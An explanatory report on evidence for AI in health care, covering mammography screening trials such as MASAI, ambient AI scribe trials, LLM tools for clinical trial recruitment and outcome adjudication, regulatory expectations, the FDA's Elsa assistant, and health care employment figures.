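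European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read every screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. In doubtful cases, radiologists usually hold a consensus meeting to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and the second reading finds few extra cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one extra cancer for every 2,300 second readings.

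Lång's team ran the MASAI trial in Sweden to test whether AI could identify the mammograms that need a second reader. From April 2021 to December 2022, they randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

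The software also marked suspicious areas when the score was 8 or higher, but the radiologists saw these marks only after a first look at the images. They made every recall decision themselves, although the researchers had told them to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

In an interim analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group, those with higher scores were much more likely to have a cancer detected. Screening found cancer in one in 14 women who scored 10, one in 212 who scored 8 or 9, and about one in 5,000 who scored 1 to 7. About 92% of all the examinations needed only one reader.

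*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for the whole trial. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the group screened without AI. With AI, they found 338 cancers among 53,043 women (6.4 per 1,000), compared with 262 among 52,872 (5.0 per 1,000) without it. There were 1,110 recalls with AI and 1,027 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

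### What "non-inferior" means

A higher detection rate can be misleading, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. These tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. If single reading missed many serious cancers, the number of interval cancers should go up.

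*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 cases with AI and 93 without it.

The researchers decided in advance to call AI-supported screening non-inferior if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening narrowly met that standard. Any increase is probably smaller than 18%, which would be about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women. The result does not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

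Screening with AI also had higher sensitivity, finding 80.5% of the cancers detected at screening or before the next one, compared with 73.8% without it. But sensitivity rises even if the extra cancers are harmless. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced at a later screening, or more than two years later, or not at all. Early detection may save lives if the cancer would eventually have surfaced, but otherwise it leads to needless treatment.

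MASAI cannot separate these possibilities. As Sánchez points out, none of its three reports measured overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble, or deaths from breast cancer. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do, compared with 45 in the other group, although about half of the increase was in the high-grade kind. The results may not apply to other hospitals, because the trial tested one AI product with one make of mammography machine, and a single, mostly experienced group of radiologists read all the images. But on the evidence so far, women in the AI group got screening at least as good as the others did, with far fewer readings.

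### Fewer readings are not the same as fewer hours

MASAI reported reading workload, the number of times a radiologist reads an examination. Lång and colleagues say they estimated the time saved and did not measure it. At 50 examinations an hour, the 36,886 readings that AI avoided in the interim analysis would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months.

Sixteen radiologists shared the reading over about 15 months, so the saving comes to roughly three hours a month each. It would have been roughly six hours if AI had sorted every woman's mammograms instead of half of them.

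The German PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), timed radiologists and followed more than 460,000 women at 12 sites. The AI tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal and alerted radiologists who were about to clear one it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalls did not rise.

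Radiologists in PRAIM chose when to use the AI, and some used it mainly for the examinations it had tagged as normal. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

Two radiologists still read every examination in PRAIM, so the AI did not reduce the number of readings. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving the examinations tagged as normal unread would have cut the number of readings by 56.7%. But radiologists using AI spent an average of only 39 seconds on each of those examinations, compared with 67 seconds on any other, so this would have saved only about 43% of the reading time.

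This matters less in MASAI, where nearly all examinations, quick or slow, were read once instead of twice. But a radiologist may take longer when she knows that nobody will read after her. AI support does not necessarily speed her up either. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes an experiment in which reading a mammogram took about two and a half minutes with or without it.

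Results from Denmark and Britain also show fewer readings with AI, though the reductions were smaller than in Sweden. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* that routine use of AI in the Danish capital region cut readings by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5%, while cancer detection rose by about one per 1,000. In their own study, GEMINI, 10,889 women in north-east Scotland had the usual double reading while an AI read the same images in the background. Radiologists then reviewed 1,345 examinations that they had cleared but the AI had flagged as suspicious. They recalled 55 of the women and found 11 more cancers.

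De Vries and colleagues then simulated 17 ways of using the AI. In their main version, the AI replaced the second reader when its result matched the first reader's decision not to recall a woman, and it could also trigger the extra look. Human readings fell by 31% if one radiologist took that extra look, but only by 19% if three did. These savings do not apply to the roughly one-tenth of examinations that the AI could not read.

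### What one saved reading is worth in Norway

Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, worked out what share of radiologists' time goes on screen-reading in Norway's national programme. In 2024, the programme screened 247,122 women, and two radiologists read each examination. The researchers allowed one minute per reading:

- 247,122 examinations × 2 readings × 1 minute = 494,244 minutes, or about 8,237 hours.
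- At seven hours a day, that is 1,177 working days.
- At 180 working days a year, after allowing for meetings, training and sickness, it is 6.5 person-years.

Norway's 16 breast centres have 70.7 radiologist positions, and reading screening mammograms takes up about 9% of the radiologists' time. If AI replaced one of the two readers of each woman's mammograms, it would save 3.3 person-years, or about 4.5% of their time.

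Even this estimate is probably too high. The mean reading time in the programme's records was 41 seconds, which the researchers rounded up to avoid underestimating the work. At 41 seconds, the saving would be closer to 3%. However, some centres had vacant posts, so reading would take up a somewhat larger share of their remaining radiologists' work.

The share is small because breast radiologists do much else. They examine women with lumps and other symptoms, and screening itself creates slower work:

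| Task in Norwegian screening, 2024 | Number | Radiologist time for each | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 494,244 | 1 minute | 6.5 |
| Consensus discussion | 17,809 | 12.5 minutes (5 minutes for an average of 2.5 radiologists) | 2.9 |
| Assessment after recall | 7,840 | 60 minutes | 6.2 |

One recall takes as much of a radiologist's time as 60 readings, so a small rise in recalls can cancel the time saved by a large cut in readings. Hovda and colleagues calculated that if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, assessments would take 10.8 person-years instead of 6.2. The extra 4.6 person-years would exceed the 3.3 that AI had saved. On their assumptions, the saving disappears once the recall rate reaches about 4.8%.

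A rise that large looks unlikely. In MASAI, the recall rate rose from 1.9% to 2.1%. The same increase in Norway would mean about 370 more recalls a year and use up about a tenth of the time saved. If recalls fell by a fifth, as they did in Denmark, Norway would save 1.3 person-years on top of the 3.3. The effect on recalls is therefore worth measuring in any hospital that wants to save time, especially in the United States. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the US recall rate at 10–12%, compared with roughly 3–7% in Europe. American programmes also normally use a single reader, so they have no second reading to remove.

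Hospitals would save more staff time if AI cleared low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. Based on MASAI's interim figures, if nobody had read the 30,464 examinations that scored 1 to 7, radiologists in the AI group would have made about 15,900 readings, 81% fewer than the 83,231 under standard double reading. But six of the 244 cancers that screening found would have gone undetected, at least until they showed up in some other way. The AI also would not have had information about any lump or other symptom a woman had mentioned. Such reports prompted 114 of the 440 recalls among women who scored 1 to 9.

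In Norway, an 81% cut in readings would save about 5.3 person-years, or 7.5% of breast radiologists' time. If AI did all the reading, it would save 9%. These savings would be useful where radiologists are scarce, but they are much less than half of the radiologists' workload. Hovda and colleagues add that AI needs local testing and continuing quality checks by radiologists, physicists and IT staff, which would offset some of the saving. They conclude that the main benefit of AI in screening may be the extra cancers it finds.

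### Randomised trials of AI scribes

Doctors spend much more of their day on notes than breast radiologists spend on screening mammograms, so an ambient scribe should be able to save more time. Two randomised trials have tested this.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial that began in November 2024 at the University of California, Los Angeles. Paul Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to use a rival called Nabla, or to continue as before. Time spent on each note fell by 9.5% more with Nabla than in the control group. With DAX, the difference was 1.7% and could easily be due to chance.

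The AI scribe Nabla saved little time per note. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a drop of 41 seconds. The control group, which had no AI, also got 18 seconds faster, so the gain from Nabla was about 23 seconds per note. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that is less than eight minutes a day.

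The doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. If the whole gain came from those visits, Nabla saved about 78 seconds each time a doctor used it. A doctor who used it all day would then save more time, although the doctors may have picked the visits where it helped most.

The second trial took place at the University of Wisconsin and its health system. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that 66 clinicians received the scribe in three waves of 22. Those still waiting served as a comparison for those who had started. Consultant360 reports that the scribe reduced documentation time by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day over 24 weeks. The software's maker did not fund the trial, according to *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by two of the researchers,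 Afshar and Baumann (2026).

Non-randomised studies have found similar savings in much larger groups. In April 2026, JAMA published a comparison of 1,809 clinicians who used AI scribes with about 6,770 who did not, at five American academic health systems. Pennic (2026) reports that users spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. According to TechTarget, primary care clinicians saved about 27 minutes, and so did clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits.

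*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviews two more studies. In one, 99 DAX users saved about 46 seconds per patient compared with similar colleagues. In the other, 332 physicians took 57 seconds less per note after they began using an AI scribe called Abridge, but the study had no control group.

Put on a common scale, for a doctor who sees 20 patients in an eight-hour day, these results look like this:

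| Study | Comparison | Approximate saving per day |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | Randomised | 8 minutes |
| UCLA, DAX | Randomised | No clear saving |
| Wisconsin | Randomised | 22 minutes |
| Five health systems | Users and non-users | 16 minutes |
| DAX, 99 clinicians | Matched colleagues | 15 minutes |
| Abridge, 332 physicians | Before and after | 19 minutes |

The true average saving is probably between a few minutes and half an hour a day, but this is still uncertain. An August 2026 meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rated the evidence for a time saving as low in certainty, and its pooled estimate did not rule out an increase in time spent. The UCLA trial tested products from late 2024, and newer ones may save more time.

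*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a programme in two emergency departments where human scribes cut doctors' documentation time by 36%, far more than either AI product did at UCLA. Emergency departments differ from outpatient clinics, and the UCLA doctors left the AI off most of the time, so this does not prove that human scribes are better at the job. But a scribe's own hours also count as staff time, so a hospital that replaces a human scribe with AI can save a full working day of staff time even if the doctor saves none.

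### Less burnout without much time saved

The scribes seem to improve doctors' well-being more than would be expected from the time they save. At UCLA, burnout scores improved by about 7% compared with the control group. Doctors' ratings of the effort their work demanded, on a scale of 0 to 400, fell by 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla, though the Nabla result was just short of statistical significance. The DAX ratings fell even though its users saved no measurable time. In Wisconsin, the scribe reduced exhaustion and detachment from work but did not significantly increase professional fulfilment.

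Doctors in both trials knew whether they had the AI, so some of the improvement could come from enthusiasm for a new tool. The effect looks larger in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which had no control group. It surveyed 263 clinicians in six health systems and found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The randomised trials suggest that part of this drop is real, but a month is short, and clinicians who agree to try a scribe may expect to like it.

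Rebecca Mishuris, a senior author on the JAMA study, said the time saved was unlikely to explain the changes in burnout that other research had found, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. A doctor who doesn't have to type while a patient talks may find the visit less tiring even if it takes just as long. UCLA's physicians said the tools helped them engage with patients.

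Asking doctors is an unreliable way to measure how much time an AI scribe saves them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap* cites a study of 252 physicians in which 86.5% believed that their documentation time had fallen. According to computer records, those physicians were no more likely than the others to have saved time.

### The time spent checking drafts

The UCLA figures should already include most of the time doctors spent correcting drafts, because they are based on how long a doctor worked on each note. But they don't show how carefully the doctor read the draft. A doctor who skims it and signs will save more time than one who reads every line, as Meijer and de Jong recommend. An extra 30 seconds per note would cut a saving of 57 seconds roughly in half and eliminate the 23-second saving from Nabla.

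Doctors still need to read the drafts. Physicians at UCLA said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often missing information or wrong pronouns, and they reported one mild safety incident. In Wisconsin, the notes scored between 3.97 and 4.99 out of 5 on different aspects of quality. *The doctor's blind spot* mentions a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which about 95% of AI notes were free of significant errors. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about one note a day with a significant error, and she would have to read all 20 to find it.

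The same article describes an evaluation by University of Washington researchers, presented at the American College of Physicians' 2026 meeting. AI notes consistently scored lower than notes written by people, including on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. The researchers concluded that AI scribes can reduce the burden of documentation but cannot replace human review.

The lower scores for thoroughness matter most for the time saved. A doctor can notice an invented diagnosis by reading the draft, but to catch a missing allergy she has to compare the draft with her memory of the visit. This is slower than proofreading, and it gets harder if she leaves her notes until the evening.

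In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a 2026 simulation of primary care visits, documentation took up 36.3% of the encounter without AI and 11.2% with it. But clinicians also had to review and edit the AI's note, and once the researchers counted that time, the encounter was not significantly shorter.

### Where the saved time goes

Clinicians use some of the saved time to see more patients. In the JAMA study, clinicians with AI scribes added about half a visit a week, and the heaviest users added one. Users spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record per eight patient hours, or about 67 minutes over a 40-hour week of appointments. If a visit takes 20 to 30 minutes, the extra half visit would take 10 to 15 of those minutes. The study does not account for the rest. A commentary published with the study raised the question of whether patients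 would be any better off even if the savings grew, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*.

A little of the saved time may also go to other computer work, such as messages or test results. The same clinicians saved 16 minutes on documentation but only 13.4 minutes in the health record overall, although this gap is small enough to be noise.

The evidence conflicts on whether AI note-writing tools reduce after-hours work. Clinicians in the six-system survey reported spending less time on notes after hours. But in the matched comparison of 99 DAX users, after-hours time in the record rose significantly, even though total documentation time per patient fell. Those doctors may have saved time during the visit and then checked the drafts at home. The DAX study is more convincing because it used computer records and a comparison group.

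There is still little evidence of how radiologists use the time AI saves. In a news release from The Lancet that AJMC quotes, Gommers said that the MASAI results do not support replacing staff, and hoped that the freed time would go to other clinical tasks. MASAI counted readings and cancers, but did not track what radiologists did with the time saved. Screening centres could measure how long women with symptoms wait, and a shorter wait would be a good sign that the time had gone to patients.

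None of these studies was designed to measure whether hospitals cut posts. Hospitals would find it hard to cut doctors' posts directly because the savings are small and scattered. Norway's 3.3 person-years are spread over 16 centres, and the largest centre would save about a third of one position. If 100 doctors at a clinic each saved 16 minutes a day, the total would equal the working time of about three doctors, but the clinic could use it only if it could fit more patients into those scattered minutes. So far, the measured gain is half a visit a week. Human scribes are more exposed because note-writing is their whole job, so a clinic can stop hiring them without having to combine minutes saved by different people.

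## AI processing of data for medical research

Medical researchers also use the notes that doctors and scribes write. When a drug company tests whether a new pill prevents heart attacks, for example, a research coordinator at each hospital reads patients' charts to find people who meet the trial's entry criteria. During the trial, staff copy facts such as blood pressure readings and hospital stays from the charts into a database. In studies of old records, chart abstractors do this copying. Coders, whose work resembles that of billing coders, translate side effects into standard terms, so that "threw up twice" and "vomiting" count as the same thing. Data managers query entries that make no sense, such as a discharge date before the admission date. Finally, in a step called adjudication, a committee of specialists reads the file on each suspected heart attack and decides whether it was one.

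All of this takes time because many important details are in free text. *Translating evidence into practice* explains that a database search can narrow the list of candidates for a trial, but symptoms and other illnesses often appear only in the notes. It also reports that only about 7% of adults with cancer enrol in treatment studies.

### Finding patients for a trial

Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes a trial, published in JAMA in 2025, in which Ozan Unlu and colleagues tested whether an LLM could speed up the coordinator's search. They randomly assigned 4,476 patients to AI-assisted or manual screening for a heart failure study. In the AI group, a tool called RECTIFIER compared each patient's notes with the entry criteria, and staff then quickly reviewed the charts it had marked as eligible. In the manual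 group, staff read the charts themselves. The people who phoned eligible patients to invite them did not know which method had identified each patient.

Over the same period, AI-assisted screening found 458 eligible patients, of whom 35 enrolled, while manual screening found 284, of whom 19 enrolled. The trial mainly measured how long it took to establish that a patient was eligible. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) reports that AI-assisted screening did this at 1.78 times the rate of manual screening.

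The extra patients seem to have been suitable, since about 7.6% of the eligible patients in the AI group enrolled, compared with 6.7% in the manual group. But staff did not review the charts that RECTIFIER rejected, so the trial cannot show how many suitable patients it missed. An earlier test on old records is reassuring, because *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that the tool was 97.9–100% accurate across 13 criteria, compared with 91.7–100% for study staff. Unlu and two of the senior researchers hold equity in the company AIwithCare.

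The oncologist Ravi Parikh and colleagues ran another randomised trial, using the records of 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer. In *Ravi B. Parikh*, a post about the results, Parikh reports that staff were 76% accurate with AI and 71% without it, but took about 37 minutes per chart either way. He thinks staff with AI spent less time looking for information and more time checking the AI's work.

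The benefit varied by criterion. Accuracy rose from 81% to 91% on tumour biomarkers but fell on performance status, a rating of how well a patient copes with daily activities. Staff did worse with the AI than without it when it was badly wrong, and they did worse than the AI alone when they doubted its correct answers.

Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* also reports that the AI alone was less accurate than the human reviewers. The result therefore fits the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI tended to outperform either alone when people alone outperformed AI alone. Ezekiel Emanuel, who expects AI alone to overtake physicians at diagnosis, co-authored the trial. Mendel.ai, an AI company, funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis.

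The two trials probably differ on time because staff in Parikh's trial reviewed every chart, while Unlu's staff could skip those the AI had rejected. Skipping charts saves time but misses any patients the AI wrongly rejected, and those patients may not be a random group. Winship notes that screening errors tend to affect underrepresented groups more, since their records are often scattered across several health systems. Unlu's team found no significant differences by race, gender or ethnicity between the patients the two methods enrolled, but with 54 patients they could have detected only a large difference.

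Other tools look promising in less realistic tests. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, a 2026 review, cites a user study in which a system called TrialGPT cut screening time by 42.6%. According to the review, nobody has yet shown such gains in routine work at trial sites.

### Extracting facts and judging outcomes

Accuracy figures can make data extraction tools seem better than they are. The 2026 meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* gives a pooled accuracy of 93% for tools that identify eligibility criteria in patients' records. But their sensitivity was 80%, so they missed one in five of the facts they should have found. Accuracy can still be high because most patients lack any particular characteristic, as in the plasma-cell example.

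Extracting events from patient records was also the weak point in an early attempt to automate adjudication. In *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models*, Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to decide whether deaths in trials run by the drug company Eli Lilly had cardiovascular causes. About 96% of the events the system extracted were correct, but it found only 71% of the relevant ones. Its final decisions matched the experts' in 68% of cases.

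A second LLM then graded the system's explanations on several criteria. They scored 0.98 out of 1 for logical consistency but only 0.31 for getting the timeline right. A reviewer who trusted an explanation because it was coherent would often have been misled. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so we can infer little about current models from the 68%, but a coherent explanation is still weak evidence that its dates are right.

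More recently, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave a small, specially trained model a narrower task in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*. They used 1,046 recorded phone calls from a Chinese heart trial. From each transcript, the model determined whether the patient was the one speaking, and whether the patient had died, been hospitalized, had surgery or taken medication. Its answers matched those of experienced follow-up staff 93.7% of the time. On calls from one of the three hospitals, the model matched the staff 92.3% of the time, compared with 83.4% for four radiology trainees.

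That comparison favours the model because the trainees had each done only about 30 such interviews, while the model had learned from calls labelled by the same experts whose answers were used to score it. The phone calls were also a poor source for some outcomes. Medical records showed which patients had undergone coronary angiography, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The experts identified only 64% of those patients from the calls and the model identified 65%, so a model that agrees closely with experts can still be wrong about what happened to the patient.

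Shi and colleagues also calculated what would happen if staff accepted every "no" from the model and checked only its "yes" answers. Staff would have 57% fewer answers to check and would miss about 15 of the 588 true "yes" answers (2.6%). The time saved would be less than 57%. About four in five patients were taking medication, so staff would still have to open most calls to check at least one "yes".

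AI can also help coordinators understand the trial itself. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), coordinators extracted information from trial protocols faster and more accurately with AI than without it. Coordinators can check this output against a single document, which is much easier than checking AI output about a patient against years of notes.

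### How missed outcomes can bias a trial

An AI error in clinical care can hurt the patient whose record was misread. AI used in research often processes records long after treatment, so an error may not affect that patient, and nobody has a reason to complain. The harm comes later, if doctors treat thousands of other people based on a wrong result.

Suppose a trial gives a drug to 5,000 people and a placebo to another 5,000. The drug has no effect on the heart, but it upsets the stomach, so people who take it see doctors more often and have longer records. The AI that searches the records for heart attacks misses more of them in longer records.

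| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Actual heart attacks | 500 | 500 |
| Share the AI finds | 90% | 72% |
| Heart attacks in the trial's data | 450 | 360 |

The trial would appear to show that a useless drug cut heart attacks by 20%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about one in 1,000 trials, so the usual statistical test would not reveal the error. The AI's overall accuracy would not reveal it either, because if the AI raised no false alarms, it would have classified 9,810 of the 10,000 people correctly (98.1%).

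In general, if the AI records no false events, the trial's risk ratio is:

observed ratio = true ratio × (*s*<sub>drug</sub> / *s*<sub>placebo</sub>)

Here *s* is the share of real events that the AI finds in each group. In the example, the observed ratio is 1 × 0.72/0.90 = 0.80. If the AI had missed 20% of heart attacks in both groups, the two shares would have cancelled out and the ratio would have been correct. But the trial would still have had fewer events to analyse, making it more likely to miss a real benefit.

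False events distort the ratio even when they are evenly spread. If a drug really cut heart attacks from 500 to 400 and the AI added 100 false ones to each group, the trial would compare 600 with 500. The drug would appear to cut heart attacks by 17% instead of 20%.

Shi and colleagues checked whether their model performed differently in the two groups of the heart trial. Its sensitivity was 96.9% in one and 98.1% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance and would shift a risk ratio by only about 1%. But for medication use, the model's agreement with the experts differed between the groups. Researchers therefore need to compare the model's performance between groups for each outcome.

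The way a trial uses AI can also affect its measurements. In *The Framework That Survives Bad Models* (2025), researchers rescored spinal images from a completed drug trial. When the AI acted as an independent reader, it overestimated the damage in both groups. When it supported a human reader, the scores were close to the originals. Both methods led to the same conclusion about the drug, probably because the AI's overestimate affected the two groups alike.

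An AI's errors can also change during a study. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4 on calls from one hospital at three times. It correctly recognised 90.8% of the true "no" answers in September 2023, 80.8% in January 2024 and 97.5% in April 2025. In a randomised trial that follows both groups at the same time, such a change would affect the groups about equally. But if researchers compared patients from before and after a new treatment was introduced, they could mistake the effect of a software update for an effect of the treatment.

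### How many records to check

Research teams usually lack the resources to recheck every record, so they check a sample. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the number of records to check is about three divided by the AI's error rate. The same rule applied to safety incidents in Utah's refill pilot.

| AI's error rate | Records to check for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
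| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Finding one error shows that the AI makes mistakes, but not whether those mistakes are biased. In the heart attack example, 3.0% of the people the AI cleared in the drug group had actually had a heart attack, compared with 1.1% in the placebo group. Checking 100 cleared records from each group would turn up about three missed heart attacks in the drug group and one in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the team would have to check about 860 cleared records in each group.

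Teams can save effort by sending experts the most doubtful cases. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. Its LLM decides where one course of cancer treatment ends and the next begins. Clinicians review some cases, and the system uses their verdicts to adjust its confidence, estimate how many errors remain and choose which cases need human review. A team should still check some cases at random, because an LLM can be wrong even when it is confident.

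In double extraction, which is more thorough, two people extract the same facts separately and a third settles any disagreement. If each gets 5% of records wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 0.25% of records. *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* used this method, with a senior oncologist settling disagreements, to create the answer key for a comparison of five LLMs with people. An AI could replace one of the two extractors, but the remaining person would have to work without seeing its answers, because automation bias could otherwise lead them to repeat its mistakes.

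Agreement between reviewers can mislead in another way. If a side effect is rare and two reviewers each answer "no" for 95% of patients at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the reviewers agree on 95% of patients but would agree on 90.5% by chance, kappa is 0.045/0.095, or about 0.47, which is much less impressive. *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026) uses kappa to compare reviewers who looked for skin side effects with and without an LLM. Two reviewers who see the same LLM suggestion may agree more often even when it is wrong, so the researchers also compared the answers with a specialist's.

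### What regulators expect

ICH E6(R3) is the international guideline for good clinical practice in trials of medicines that companies plan to submit to regulators. Its main part took effect in the EU in July 2025, and Galio (2026), in *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*, notes that the FDA released its version in September 2025. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the company that sponsors a trial and the investigators who run it at each site can delegate tasks but remain responsible for them. A sponsor that pays an AI firm to extract data is therefore still responsible for the quality of the data.

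Several of the guideline's rules for computer systems bear directly on AI:

- The responsible party must validate a system before use, and validate later changes according to their risk. A sponsor should therefore retest an LLM after an update like those that changed GPT-4's answers.
- The system must keep an audit trail, a log that preserves the original entry and shows each change, when it happened and, where appropriate, why. Nobody may switch it off.
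- Corrections must be traceable to the person or computer system that made them.
- Monitors may check data against patients' records by sampling, and may need a larger sample if earlier checks found problems.

The guideline also says that adjudication committees should typically not know which treatment a patient received. An AI that reads the whole chart may be able to infer the treatment unless someone first removes the details that reveal it.

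The guideline sets no maximum error rate. Sponsors choose acceptable limits for the risks that matter most in their trial. The guideline also does not bind a hospital that uses AI to study old records outside a trial, although chart abstractors do much of their work in such studies. An annex on trials that use ordinary health records takes effect in the EU in January 2027.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under the draft, a company first defines the question the AI will help to answer and the AI's role in answering it. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the AI's output influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The company plans tests as rigorous as the risk requires, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that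 use. An AI that counts heart attacks without human review would need much stronger evidence than one whose results are all reviewed by a committee.

### Elsa, the FDA's own assistant

FDA staff who review companies' evidence have had access to an LLM called Elsa since the agency launched it in June 2025. Athni, in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, lists its original uses, which included summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels, reviewing trial protocols and choosing sites to inspect. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, claimed that one reviewer had finished a task in six minutes that used to take a couple of days (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025).

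Two months before the launch, the US health department had dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees. It began rehiring some of them in May.

Officials and staff disagreed about how reliable Elsa was. In June, officials said it could not hallucinate, or invent content, when staff used it on document libraries, according to RAPS's *FDA*. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* reports that three employees told CNN in July that it had made up studies or misrepresented real ones. One source said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable."

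According to Futurism, the health department replied that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version. But Makary and the FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate. Limiting an LLM to a set of documents makes it less likely to invent a study, but the model can still misdescribe a real one. Neither the employees' complaints nor Makary's six-minute example includes an error rate, and it is unclear from the example how long the reviewer spent checking the result.

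Elsa has since become more central to the agency's work. Version 4.0, released in May 2026, connects to a platform that combines more than 40 FDA data systems, so staff can search them through Elsa instead of gathering the documents themselves. Athni warns that an error can now spread further through a review, that reviewers may lose skill if they read less of the original evidence, and that sudden staff cuts could leave too few people to check Elsa's output.

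### Research jobs

There is little evidence about how AI has affected research jobs. The FDA dismissals came before Elsa, so they do not show that AI displaced reviewers. Parikh says that AI makes research staff better and does not replace them, but his trial measured accuracy and time, not staffing. The trial does suggest that a hospital using AI this way would have no spare hours to justify cutting jobs.

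Unlu's method could have a larger effect, because it nearly doubled enrolment over the same period. A hospital could use it to fill trials faster with the same coordinators, or to fill them at the old speed with fewer. The choice probably depends on whether the hospital has other trials waiting and the money to run them. Coordinators also do work that RECTIFIER does not, such as arranging visits and talking to patients. Chart abstractors, like human scribes, are more exposed because most of their job is a task AI can do, in this case extracting information from records.

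## What has happened to jobs in health care

Health care has led US job growth while hospitals have been adopting AI, but some health care occupations have shrunk. The number of medical transcriptionists, who turn doctors' recorded dictation into written reports, has fallen by more than half since 2010. Radiologists are in short supply, although an AI pioneer predicted in 2016 that software would by now do their work better than they could.

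### Counts and projections

Counts of the people in an occupation show what has happened to its jobs, while projections of how many it will employ later and scores for how many of its tasks AI could do don't. People often confuse the three when they argue about AI and jobs.

The first three rows of the table below come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists*, *Medical Records Specialists* and *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants*. The last row comes from a study described in HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055*.

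| Occupation | Count | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Medical transcriptionists | 42,000 (2025) | 40,200 by 2035 (−4%) |
| Medical records specialists, including billing coders | 200,700 (2025) | 216,300 by 2035 (+8%) |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 850,000 (2024) | 885,300 by 2034 (+4%) |
| Radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients | 37,482 (2023) | 47,119 by 2055 (+26%) |

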